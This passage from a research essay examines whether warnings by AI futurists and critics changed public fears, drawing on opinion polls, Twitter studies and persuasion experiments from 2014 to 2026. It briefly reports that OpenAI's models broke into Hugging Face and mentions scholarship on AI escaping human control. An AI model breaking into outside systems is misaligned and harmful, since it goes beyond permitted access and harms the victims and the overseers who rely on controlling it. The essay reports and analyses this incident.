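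Vinsel's charge differs from the accusation that company heads warn of doom to advertise, because the critics he describes can be sincere, unpaid and hostile to a company and still give it publicity. He argued from examples and did not measure what audiences came to believe. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) cites him for the point that critics as well as developers describe AI in magical or superhuman terms. Researchers at DeepMind, for example, called their game-playing program AlphaZero "superhuman" and said it had learned "without human knowledge", although people had designed it and understood the rules of the games.

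A critic who repeats a company's claim is guilty of criti-hype only if the claim is false. A critic who said that AlphaZero played better than any person, for example, was reporting a fact. Sceptics also make errors. Dismissing every claim avoids the work of checking, just as believing every claim does. Thais described safe self-driving cars as beyond the immediate horizon when Waymo's driverless cars were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco.

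In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a more careful version of the complaint against people who warn about extinction. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI escaping human control and found that the papers made many bold claims with little support and tended to describe AI as a human rival. They think such scenarios resemble hype because the stakes are so high that the media and politicians can't ignore them. However, they considered only articles in two academic databases, and they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's best-known arguments are in books, so those arguments may not have the same weaknesses.

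### Trying the theories on Kurzweil and Marcus

Theories of this kind are usually about advocates. If they describe how public argument about technology works, they should also apply to critics. Gary Marcus is a good test case because, like Kurzweil, he has a scientific background, a public following and a list of predictions that others have scored.

In the sociology of expectations, funders withdraw their support when forecasts fail. Both men kept their audiences after their forecasts failed, because their readers had invested nothing and so had nothing to withdraw. The theory also applies to critics, who raise expectations of their own. When Marcus says that larger models will never be reliable, he is also making a promise about the combined methods he has recommended for years, and a funder who believed him would move money towards them.

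Natale and Ballatore's idea that opponents keep each other in the public eye fits Marcus and Kurzweil better. Marcus could reply to Altman and Musk about the Singularity only because they had announced one. In May 2023 a US Senate committee seated Altman and Marcus at the same table as witnesses. Kurzweil became better known during the backlash of 2009 and 2010, but this doesn't show that the attacks helped him. Publicity for the films about him may have brought new admirers and new critics at the same time, which would be a simpler explanation.

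Futurists and their critics both do boundary work, drawing lines between credible experts and everyone else. Kurzweil presents himself as someone who reads measurements off a graph, while his critics place him among the preachers. Marcus complained that the company heads had never defined the Singularity, a charge that separates people who make testable claims from salesmen. His opponents say that he avoids being tested himself by moving the goalposts. These disputes are about who deserves to be believed, and they do little to explain why so many people were listening.

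Geraci's account explains only Kurzweil's audience. Marcus offers neither eternal life nor the end of the world, and he still has a public. People may read him for different reasons, such as relief, professional interest or dislike of AI companies. These figures probably attract audiences for more than one reason.

### Which theories could turn out wrong?

Some of these theories lead to predictions that researchers could check. Others are so flexible that almost any event would fit them.

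| Theory | What should happen if it is right | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sociology of expectations | People's forecasts depend on their place in the research network | Researchers at AI companies see fewer obstacles to automating research than academics do |
| Imaginaries | The same book does better where it matches a country's shared vision | Nobody has compared the reception of one futurist's book across countries |
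| Apocalyptic AI | People raised with stories of the end times find the Singularity more believable | Geraci's survey measured reading, not upbringing |
| Existential hope and despair | Anxious people are likelier to join, donate or recruit | Observation of people who had already joined |
| Technological myth | Disputed claims hold attention longer than undisputed ones | Two magazines, with no comparison subject |
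| Visioneers | Those who build as well as write attract more followers | Yudkowsky and Bostrom are exceptions |
| Boundary work | Writers redefine real expertise when their opponent changes | Tyndall's speeches |
| Criti-hype | Readers of alarmed criticism think a product more powerful than non-readers do | Examples only |

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, proposed that people's expectations vary with their position in the network. This claim has the best support, because the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed divided much as it predicts. Vinsel's claim would be the easiest to test, since an experimenter could give people either an alarmed or a neutral article about a product and ask them what the product can do.

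The myth theory is the hardest to refute because it holds that critics spread the story when they object to it and let believers spread it unopposed when they don't. Geraci's theory has a similar problem. In 2008 the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity in which most contributors thought it centuries away or impossible. He counts the report as a sign of the movement's growing influence because the editors found the subject worth discussing. The report is reasonable evidence of attention, but it would be useful to know what he would have counted as a sign of decline. Researchers could repair both theories by saying in advance how much attention they expect an idea to get with critics and without them.

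### Can a popular belief be explained and still be true?

The main objection to all this work is that explaining why people believe something doesn't show that the belief is false. Most people think the Earth is round because a teacher told them so, and they are right. Even if Kurzweil's readers believe him because they want to live forever, AI may still reach human level by 2029.

Some sociologists study why futurists win audiences and leave engineers to judge the forecasts. In 1976 David Bloor set out a principle of symmetry, that scholars should explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause. Natale and Ballatore explicitly adopt it, and quote the media scholar Vincent Mosco's remark that myths "are not true or false, but living or dead". Geraci says that the promises of immortality matter to public debate whether or not they are plausible.

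The reply is sound, but not everyone who borrows the theories keeps to it. "Myth", "hype" and "apocalyptic" sound like judgments even when scholars define them neutrally. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) calls the ideas of superintelligence and the Singularity vehicles for "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality". That may describe some believers, but it has no bearing on whether machines will surpass people. Grba's criticism is stronger when he examines the forecasts themselves, for example their assumption that a mind is a kind of computer.

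If a longing for salvation would have made the Singularity a popular idea whether or not it was coming, then its popularity is no evidence that it is coming. The same holds for the belief that AI is a normal technology, which people may also want to be true. Both sides still have evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, such as computing prices, test scores and the slow spread of earlier inventions.

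People can also make predictions about technology come true, unlike predictions about the weather. Kurzweil's graphs relied partly on Moore's Law, which chip companies had used to set research targets. Audétat gives a more dramatic case. H. G. Wells, a very popular futurist, published a novel in 1914 in which a new kind of bomb based on atomic science devastates the world. When he was asked in 1924 about the prospects for atomic technology, Wells thought it might take centuries. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1933 while fleeing Germany, and it encouraged him to keep working and later to warn that the Nazis might build such a bomb. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945.

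Popularity helps a forecast come true only when engineers can do what it describes. O'Neill's proposed space colonies attracted clubs of devoted supporters and some NASA funding in the 1970s, but nobody has built one.

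## Did famous warnings change what the public feared?

A futurist can win a devoted audience without changing what everyone else expects. A wider effect is most likely to be visible when several advocates speak at once, as in 2014 and 2015, when famous scientists and entrepreneurs warned that AI might end humanity, and again in the spring of 2023. Each burst of warnings is a rough natural experiment, because researchers can compare what people thought before and after it.

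The warnings of 2014 and 2015 seem to have changed which dangers Twitter users connected with AI. An effect on the wider public is much harder to find. Americans became more worried about extinction between 2015 and January 2023, but that increase came before the warnings of 2023, and answers to the same kind of question showed no further rise by the end of that year.

### How a warning grows as people pass it on

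In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and several colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework to explain why public alarm about a danger often bears little relation to experts' estimates of the harm.

The process begins with a signal, such as an accident, a leaked report or a speech. Newspapers, campaigners, government agencies and friends pass it on, each dropping some details and adding images of their own. This makes the signal stronger or weaker, and people respond to the version that reaches them. Their responses have further effects, such as lawsuits, higher insurance costs, new regulations and lost trust in institutions, and news of these can start the process again.

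The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 probably killed nobody, yet it helped turn Americans against nuclear power. By contrast, few people worry about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes thousands of lung cancers a year. Researchers have mostly applied the framework to events such as the Fukushima nuclear accident and Zika outbreaks. AI in 2014 was unusual because the signal consisted almost entirely of public statements by famous people.

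### Twitter after 2014

On 1 May 2014 the cosmologist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in the Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. They were responding to *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist whose mind lives on in a computer. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Elon Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" and then humanity's "biggest existential threat". In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the media as "buzzing" with the idea. Bill Gates said in January 2015 that he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned.

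In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, Neri and Cozman (2020) applied the amplification framework to Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 to find out when users began to connect AI with risk in significant numbers, and what kind of risk they meant. They found that the main image of AI risk was existential and that it became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. They attribute this to experts' public statements rather than to any disaster.

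According to Neri and Cozman, warnings by Hawking and Musk did more to shape people's idea of what could go wrong with AI than either of two earlier accidents. In May 2010 automated trading helped cause a "flash crash" on the American stock market, and in 2012 a faulty trading program nearly ruined the firm Knight Capital. Neri and Cozman also count the founding of new companies and institutes among the warnings' later effects. One such company was OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman and others announced in December 2015.

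Neri and Cozman's dating is convincing because the change on Twitter coincided with the best-known statements. But they say that showing how the idea spread would take another study to reconstruct who passed it to whom. Without that, other causes remain possible. In a later book, *The Risk Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Neri attributes people's fears partly to films, comics and television, and Hawking's article began by mentioning a film.

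A tweet about AI risk is also a poor measure of fear. Someone who posts a link to Hawking's interview may be frightened, amused or contemptuous. *Tweeting AI* (2017) compared experts who tweeted about AI with other people who did. It found that both groups were optimistic about AI's progress, though the experts were more negative. So discussion of AI risk on Twitter could become mostly about existential risk while most people who tweeted about the technology still liked it.

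Newspaper coverage increased later. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a news database for English-language articles containing both "existential risk" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search found more than 2,000 since 2005, with a clear increase from around 2017. The search term must explain part of the delay, because a reporter in 2014 would more likely have written "the end of the human race". In a smaller set of about 200 British articles, Ray Kurzweil's name disappeared after 2007, while Musk's appeared more often from 2015.

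People on both sides of the debate about AI's dangers thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made a difference. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni blamed the book for news coverage he thought alarmist. A reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the book's impact to the clarity of Bostrom's argument.

Twitter's users are younger and more interested in news than the general public, so a poll is a better guide to what most people thought. Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, shortly after this burst of warnings. It found that 16% were very worried and 28% somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. No pollster seems to have asked that question before 2014, so nobody can say whether the combined 44% was an increase.

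Monmouth's 2015 poll repeated a broader question from 1987. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good had barely risen, from 39% to 42%. The share who expected more good than harm had fallen from 20% to 11%, but that drop could have happened at any point in those 28 years.

People who followed AI news were about as worried as those who didn't, which suggests that the warnings did not frighten people through the news. The worried share was 44% among people who had heard a lot about recent developments, 42% among those who had heard a little and 47% among those who had heard nothing. But education may have hidden an effect of the news, because college graduates followed AI most closely and also worried least (28%, against 54% of people with a high-school education or less).

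### Borrowed authority

Most of the people whose warnings made headlines in 2014 were "expanding experts", famous for work in other fields. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, compiled a chronology of their warnings from 2014 to 2018, followed their statements from the press into government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found AI experts largely absent from the debate.

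It is less clear that the warnings lacked expert support. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, signed the 2014 Independent article with Hawking. In the terms of the amplification framework, the press kept Hawking's famous name but dropped Russell's, although Russell was the most qualified signatory.

Galanos shows that the warnings got onto the official agenda, but not that officials agreed with them. The White House's 2016 report on preparing for AI, for example, discussed superintelligence but concluded that such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy.

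By 2023 the leading voice warning about AI was Geoffrey Hinton, whose expertise in the field was not in doubt. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos contrasts him with Hawking and Musk, who had little or no experience of programming AI. If expertise in the subject matters to the public, Hinton's warning should have had more effect than Hawking's.

### The spring of 2023

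On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Over 50,000 people signed it within two months. In early May Hinton left Google and began to warn the public about AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

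Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked 143 early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They got 37 responses and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope that the pause would happen, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic scenario. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Many wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and several worried more about misinformation or lost jobs. These 37 people chose to reply and may not represent all 50,000 signatories. Still, their answers show how much detail a warning can lose before it reaches the public. Most of their reservations never became part of the story, and the letter gave the impression that a thousand experts feared the end of the world.

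Critics thought the warnings were doing harm. Yann LeCun called them "preposterously ridiculous". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in an article excerpted by The Living Library that "ghost stories are contagious". If fear of AI spread as easily as Whittaker suggested, polls from 2023 should show it.

On 3 April 2023, twelve days after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults on 20 November, after Hinton's departure and the extinction statement, and the figures were 18% and 25%. The trade site MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) published two more. Monmouth University (2023) had repeated its own 2015 question in late January 2023, eight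 weeks after ChatGPT came out and eight weeks before the pause letter.

| Date | Poll | At least somewhat worried or concerned | What had happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2015 | Monmouth University | 44% | Warnings from Bostrom, Musk, Hawking and Gates |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University | 55% | Release of ChatGPT |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 46% | Pause letter |
| November 2023 | YouGov | 43% | Hinton's departure and the extinction statement |
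| November–December 2024 | YouGov, in MarketingProfs | 36% | Hinton's Nobel Prize |
| March 2025 | YouGov | 37% | |
| June 2025 | YouGov | 43% | Release of *AI 2027* |

The two pollsters' figures can't be compared, because Monmouth asked about worry by telephone and YouGov asked about concern online. Neither series looks like evidence that famous warnings frightened the public. Monmouth's 11-point increase is unlikely to be due to chance, even with a 5.7-point margin of error in 2023, but it happened before the letter. In YouGov's series, concern was slightly lower after Hinton and the company heads had spoken than before, and it was lowest two months after Hinton won a Nobel Prize and repeated the warning to reporters around the world.

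The warnings may still have had an effect. YouGov began asking only after the pause letter, so the letter may already have raised the April figure. A brief surge of fear in May and June could also have faded by November.

Concern rose by six points between March and June 2025, as public opinion of AI worsened in general. Over the same three months, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 40% to 47%, and more people were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity. *AI 2027* came out in April, but a scenario about a machine takeover can hardly explain why people worried more about deepfakes.

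### The arrival of ChatGPT

Public concern about AI jumped most clearly between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. Nearly all of the 15-point rise in Pew's measure since 2021 came in that period of under eight months. According to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI was 38% in 2022, reached 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since.

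The pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement came in the same months that tens of millions of people first used a chatbot and Microsoft and Google rushed out rivals to ChatGPT. Pew finished its 2022 survey about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so an annual poll can't separate the product's effect on public opinion from that of the warnings.

Other evidence points more towards ChatGPT itself than the warnings. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) compared representative samples from 2021 and 2023 and found that Americans had become more confident in what AI could do. People would learn this from using a chatbot, though they could also have heard it from Hinton. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a study of newspaper headlines before and after ChatGPT's launch, which found that coverage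 became more frequent and more negative, with regional papers leading the change.

Monmouth's January poll offers only qualified support for the idea that AI products made the public more afraid. By then, 60% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or something like it, and worry about extinction had risen since the previous poll in 2015, while opinion about jobs and quality of life had hardly changed. But worry could have risen slowly over those eight years, and Musk had repeated his warnings throughout. As in 2015, people who had heard a lot about AI were also no more worried than people who had heard little.

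The national average held steady after 2023, but Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. In Pew's surveys, Democrats' concern rose from 46% to 56% by June 2026, while Republicans' fell from 59% to 49%. The share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 45% to 63%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a similar split on extinction, with 61% of liberals concerned in September 2026, up from 42% in 2023, and 44% of conservatives, down from 45%.

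National politics probably did more than any futurist to divide the parties over AI. Democrats' concern stood at 46% in both 2023 and 2024, when the warnings were fresh, and began to rise only in 2025, the year Donald Trump returned to office and put the government's support behind fast AI development. This timing counts against the explanation that liberals simply trust scientists such as Hinton more.

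### Concern without worry

People can tell a pollster that they are concerned about extinction and not think about it again. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 people about nine possible causes of human extinction. Two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons and the same share about a world war, 53% about a pandemic and 52% about climate change. AI came fifth, at 46%. An alien invasion concerned 25%, though few Americans are likely to worry about one regularly.

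In the same poll, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, fewer than were concerned about AI causing it. These answers are inconsistent, because extinction by AI can't be likelier than extinction from any cause. Naming a cause must have made some people say they were concerned. When YouGov asked in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, a very similar 41% were concerned.

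Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation that works closely with the effective altruism movement, surveyed 2,444 adults online in April 2023 and adjusted the results to match the American population. It estimated that 72% worried little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, though 22% thought so within fifty years. When people had to choose the single most likely cause of extinction, 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI.

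These results came a few weeks after the pause letter, when YouGov was reporting that nearly half the country was concerned. Both findings can be right, because many people will endorse a warning when a pollster repeats it to them, but far fewer had changed their everyday fears.

Small changes in wording make such polls unreliable guides to a trend. Rethink Priorities found that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, whereas Monmouth had found 9% three months earlier. But Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves and offered "about equal amounts" as an answer, which nearly half chose. The gap is therefore poor evidence that the pause letter made Americans more favorable to AI.

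People's stated reasons for worrying about AI also suggest that extinction is not their main concern. Rethink Priorities found that expecting more harm than good from AI was a stronger predictor of worry than believing in extinction from AI. Jobs are the most consistent worry. Pew Research Center (2026) notes that they were among the top reasons for concern as early as 2021, and 71% of Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024.

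### September 2026

A third burst of warnings came from inside the companies. In early September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI might wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another scientist there, put the chance of that at more than 10% within a decade, and Dario Amodei called for slower development. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, completed on 20 September, in which 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Few forecasts by a single futurist are likely to have reached so many people.

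The immediate effect was slight. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, a change that could be due to chance in a poll of 1,277 people. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

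Headlines gave more prominence to bigger numbers. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reported a Politico survey in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk of that. Neither poll had asked its question before the warnings, so neither can show that the warnings had any effect. Voters were already anxious before the warnings. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reported a survey, completed on 2 March, in which 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans.

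The warnings also came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so even a clear rise in fear that September could have been a reaction to the break-in rather than the warnings.

Futurists who warn about AI mostly fear that it will act on its own. The public, like the AI researchers who answered the University College London questionnaire, is more afraid of what people will do with it. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more concern about human use of AI than about AI acting on its own. Very few Americans in that poll wanted to stop AI completely, though most wanted it to slow down.

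### Separating one speaker from the rest

Hinton's resignation is the most promising case to study because it was sudden and involved one person. A pollster already interviewing people that week could have compared answers given just before the announcement with those given just after. ChatGPT was equally available to both groups, which would help rule out most rival explanations. The comparison would measure only the immediate reaction, and only if the two groups were otherwise alike.

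Ordinary polls are too small to detect the effect one speaker is likely to have, so the sample would have to be large. Two polls the size of YouGov's from April 2023 could detect a change of just over one point or more.

Researchers could also survey the same people several times, asking each time whom they had heard talking about AI. If those who heard Hinton became more worried than people who had started with the same opinions but hadn't heard him, that would be some evidence of his influence. It wouldn't be conclusive, since people choose what they watch, and those who watched an interview about extinction may have been growing more anxious anyway. Researchers could avoid this problem by finding an interview that was broadcast in some countries or regions but not others, then comparing places where people had the same chatbots but heard different warnings.

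None of these designs would work for the pause letter, in which thousands of people spoke at once, or for 2014, when nobody had asked the question in advance. They would work for the next famous resignation if a pollster were already asking the same question every week. An experiment that randomly assigns people to read a warning can rule out the other causes, but it can't easily reproduce months of headlines.

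## What happens when audiences hear an advocate, a critic or both?

The simplest way to look for a speaker's influence is to question people just before and just after showing them a single message. Several teams have done this with claims about AI, and debate organisers do something similar when they poll their audiences. Most of these studies are small, and advocates ran several of them.

### An evening at Harvard

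On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human goals better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions.

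Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They asked for the probability of human extinction or a similar loss of power, a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and told people to assume that companies would go on developing AI largely unimpeded. About 180 people came. Among the 89 who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them.

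The table groups these people by how much they said they had already heard of the argument that AI could destroy humanity.

| Heard before the event | People | Went up | Same | Went down | Average change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing at all | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Not given |
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
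| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 29 | 54 | 6 | +6 |

People who had heard a little or a moderate amount made up about half of the group and accounted for more than four-fifths of the rise. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and the rest did not change theirs, so the experts' overall decrease could easily be chance. Estimates before the talk were similar at every level of familiarity, but by the end of the evening newcomers were more worried than the others.

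Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, and people surprised by the talk might well have decided that they had known little beforehand. That would produce some of the same pattern even if real newcomers were no easier to persuade.

Kestin and Soares emphasize in their summary that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the evening look more persuasive than it was. People chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each range as its midpoint, so the median could only stay the same or jump. The share who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%, an increase of about seven people.

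The change is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If the 35 people who moved had each been as likely to go down as up, a split of 29 to 6 would be very rare. It is less clear how much of the movement reflects a real change of mind, because the study had no control group, such as people who answered the same questions an hour apart with an unrelated lecture in between. As Kestin and Soares acknowledge, people who have just listened politely to a speaker may also lean a little towards him when asked, even in an anonymous poll.

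The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When YouGov put the same sentence to American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed, and among Harvard undergraduates in 2024 about 40% did. The results leave out half of the people in the room, including 40 who answered before the talk but not after it, and would leave out anyone who was unimpressed and left early. Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote the study.

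People also became more confident in their estimates of the probability of human extinction. In one hour, the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%, and the least informed gained the most confidence.

### Short arguments, articles and videos

In 2024, AI Impacts, the group behind the large survey of AI researchers, ran a quicker poll of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in its main round. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven brief arguments, and then estimated it again. The answers averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so the respondents were much less worried than the Harvard audience.

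In the main round 20% of readers raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not move. The average rose by 1.3 points.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music, which is no reason to expect a catastrophe. Readers rated it the third most compelling, and two of the ten real arguments did less than the decoy to raise estimates. Some people evidently rated arguments by whether the claim was true or well put, regardless of what it implied about human survival. One participant gave an argument four out of five and cut the estimate from 26% to zero. The exact ranking is also unreliable because each argument had only about 45 readers.

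The argument from expert opinion came last, although advocates often use it. This is probably because the text implied that experts put the risk at around 5%, which a reader who had guessed 20% would reasonably find reassuring. Arguments about people misusing powerful tools or failing to keep up with events were among those that did best, while arguments about AI systems as hostile new agents did less well.

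An earlier round of the same polls comes closest to a written test of presenting both sides. AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument, and of the 40 people who took part, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. When it removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. The sample was very small, and AI Impacts compared successive rounds instead of randomly assigning people to the two versions, but the difference is large enough to take seriously. The Harvard audience also heard objections but still moved towards Soares, who was there to answer them, whereas the poll gave the advocate no chance to reply.

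People who gave their estimates with a slider changed them more often in both directions than people who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. A shift of 1.3 points is not much larger than this kind of random variation.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group that wants the public to know about such dangers, measured larger changes after showing people news articles and videos. It ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands, with one item per survey. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory also asked people to rank the most likely causes of extinction before and after seeing the item. On average, 40% moved AI up their list or added it, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the item.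 Videos had a larger effect than articles.

This study had no control group either, and its ranking question made the result likely. People who have just watched a news report about AI ending humanity will think of AI when asked to name things that might end humanity. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its American users are more liberal and better educated than Americans overall.

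A CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking seems to have been among the most effective items. Hawking's fame could be the reason, but the writer James Barrat also put the case fluently. Each group saw a different item, with its own speaker, script and pictures, so nobody can tell from this design which of these made the clip effective.

AI experts barely changed their views when Field tried to persuade them. In the same survey that found them clustering into two camps, he randomly gave each expert one of four passages to read. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off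 our AIs if they behave badly."

The experts' concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the three warnings had much the same effect as the Wired article. Readers found Russell's passage the most plausible. One expert objected to a reading that extrapolated from growth in computing power, and compared it to the reasoning in Kurzweil's books. Only 87 of the 111 experts reached the final part of the survey, which left about 22 per passage, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Still, Field's result fits the Harvard one, where the people who said they knew the subject best changed their views least. Field suspects that experts hold whole worldviews about AI, which a five-minute reading won't change.

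### Does it matter who says it?

To measure a source effect, a researcher has to keep the message the same and change only who delivers it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did nearly this, on a different question, in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups each read a short text about either how AI could save energy or how much electricity it uses, from either a scientist or a news outlet. The fifth group read nothing.

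The participants then rated the effect they expected AI to have on the environment, from −100 (entirely negative) to 100 (entirely positive). People who had read nothing averaged 8.5. The favourable text raised the average by 20.7 points when it came from the news and by 20.4 when it came from a scientist. The unfavourable text lowered it by 30.4 and 28.4 points respectively. Switching from one text to the other therefore changed the average by about 50 points, while switching the messenger changed it by two at most. Among the many other things the three economists measured, the messenger affected only how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it.

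Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating that varied how knowledgeable and how trustworthy the messenger was, and it had the same outcome.

Their unfavourable text, which was about AI's electricity use, also made readers more pessimistic about a subject it did not mention, AI's effect on humanity as a whole, by 10.5 points. The favourable text had no clear effect of this kind. Every version made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by about four or five points out of 100, whereas the Harvard audience became more confident after an hour with a speaker who was sure of his case.

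There are good reasons to doubt that this result applies directly to Hinton or Musk. The scientist and the journalist were anonymous, and in the news version the outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so readers could credit scientists either way. People often already have strong feelings about someone famous. The subject also matters, because most people have no fixed opinion about AI and the electricity grid, but many have had one about killer robots since childhood.

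*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, reports on tests in which groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women heard messages about AI risk and registered their reactions on a dial as they listened. In the first round, in July 2026, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

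For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three men in the script with a description of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Conservatives as well as liberals now found the catastrophic risks plausible. Engagious concluded that warnings that had sounded like conjecture in July had become reality in August.

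The firm doesn't report the number of participants or the dial scores. Some of the improvement between rounds may also come from other edits to the script. The new version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Even so, an event succeeded where three of the best-known names in the industry had failed, perhaps partly because many people distrust these executives.

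Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, and participants did not believe its promises about health, longevity, food and the economy. They doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or make a patient tutor for children. Kurzweil and Altman make roughly these promises, but a firm writing a script for the opposing side may not have made the strongest case for them.

Message testing provides a third piece of evidence, on citing authority as an argument. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of writing messages about AI and jobs or AI and children. Plain statements of the risk did better than appeals to consensus. The appeal to expert opinion had also done worst in the AI Impacts polls. Telling the public that experts are worried therefore seems to be a weak argument.

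Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle how much the speaker matters when AI futurists give warnings. It would give people an identically worded warning and attribute it to Hinton, to Altman, to a critic such as Marcus, described as having changed his mind, or to nobody. The last two versions would be the most interesting, because a warning may be more persuasive from someone the audience expects to say the opposite, and the unattributed version would show whether the message needs a famous name to be effective.

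### Which dangers get a reaction?

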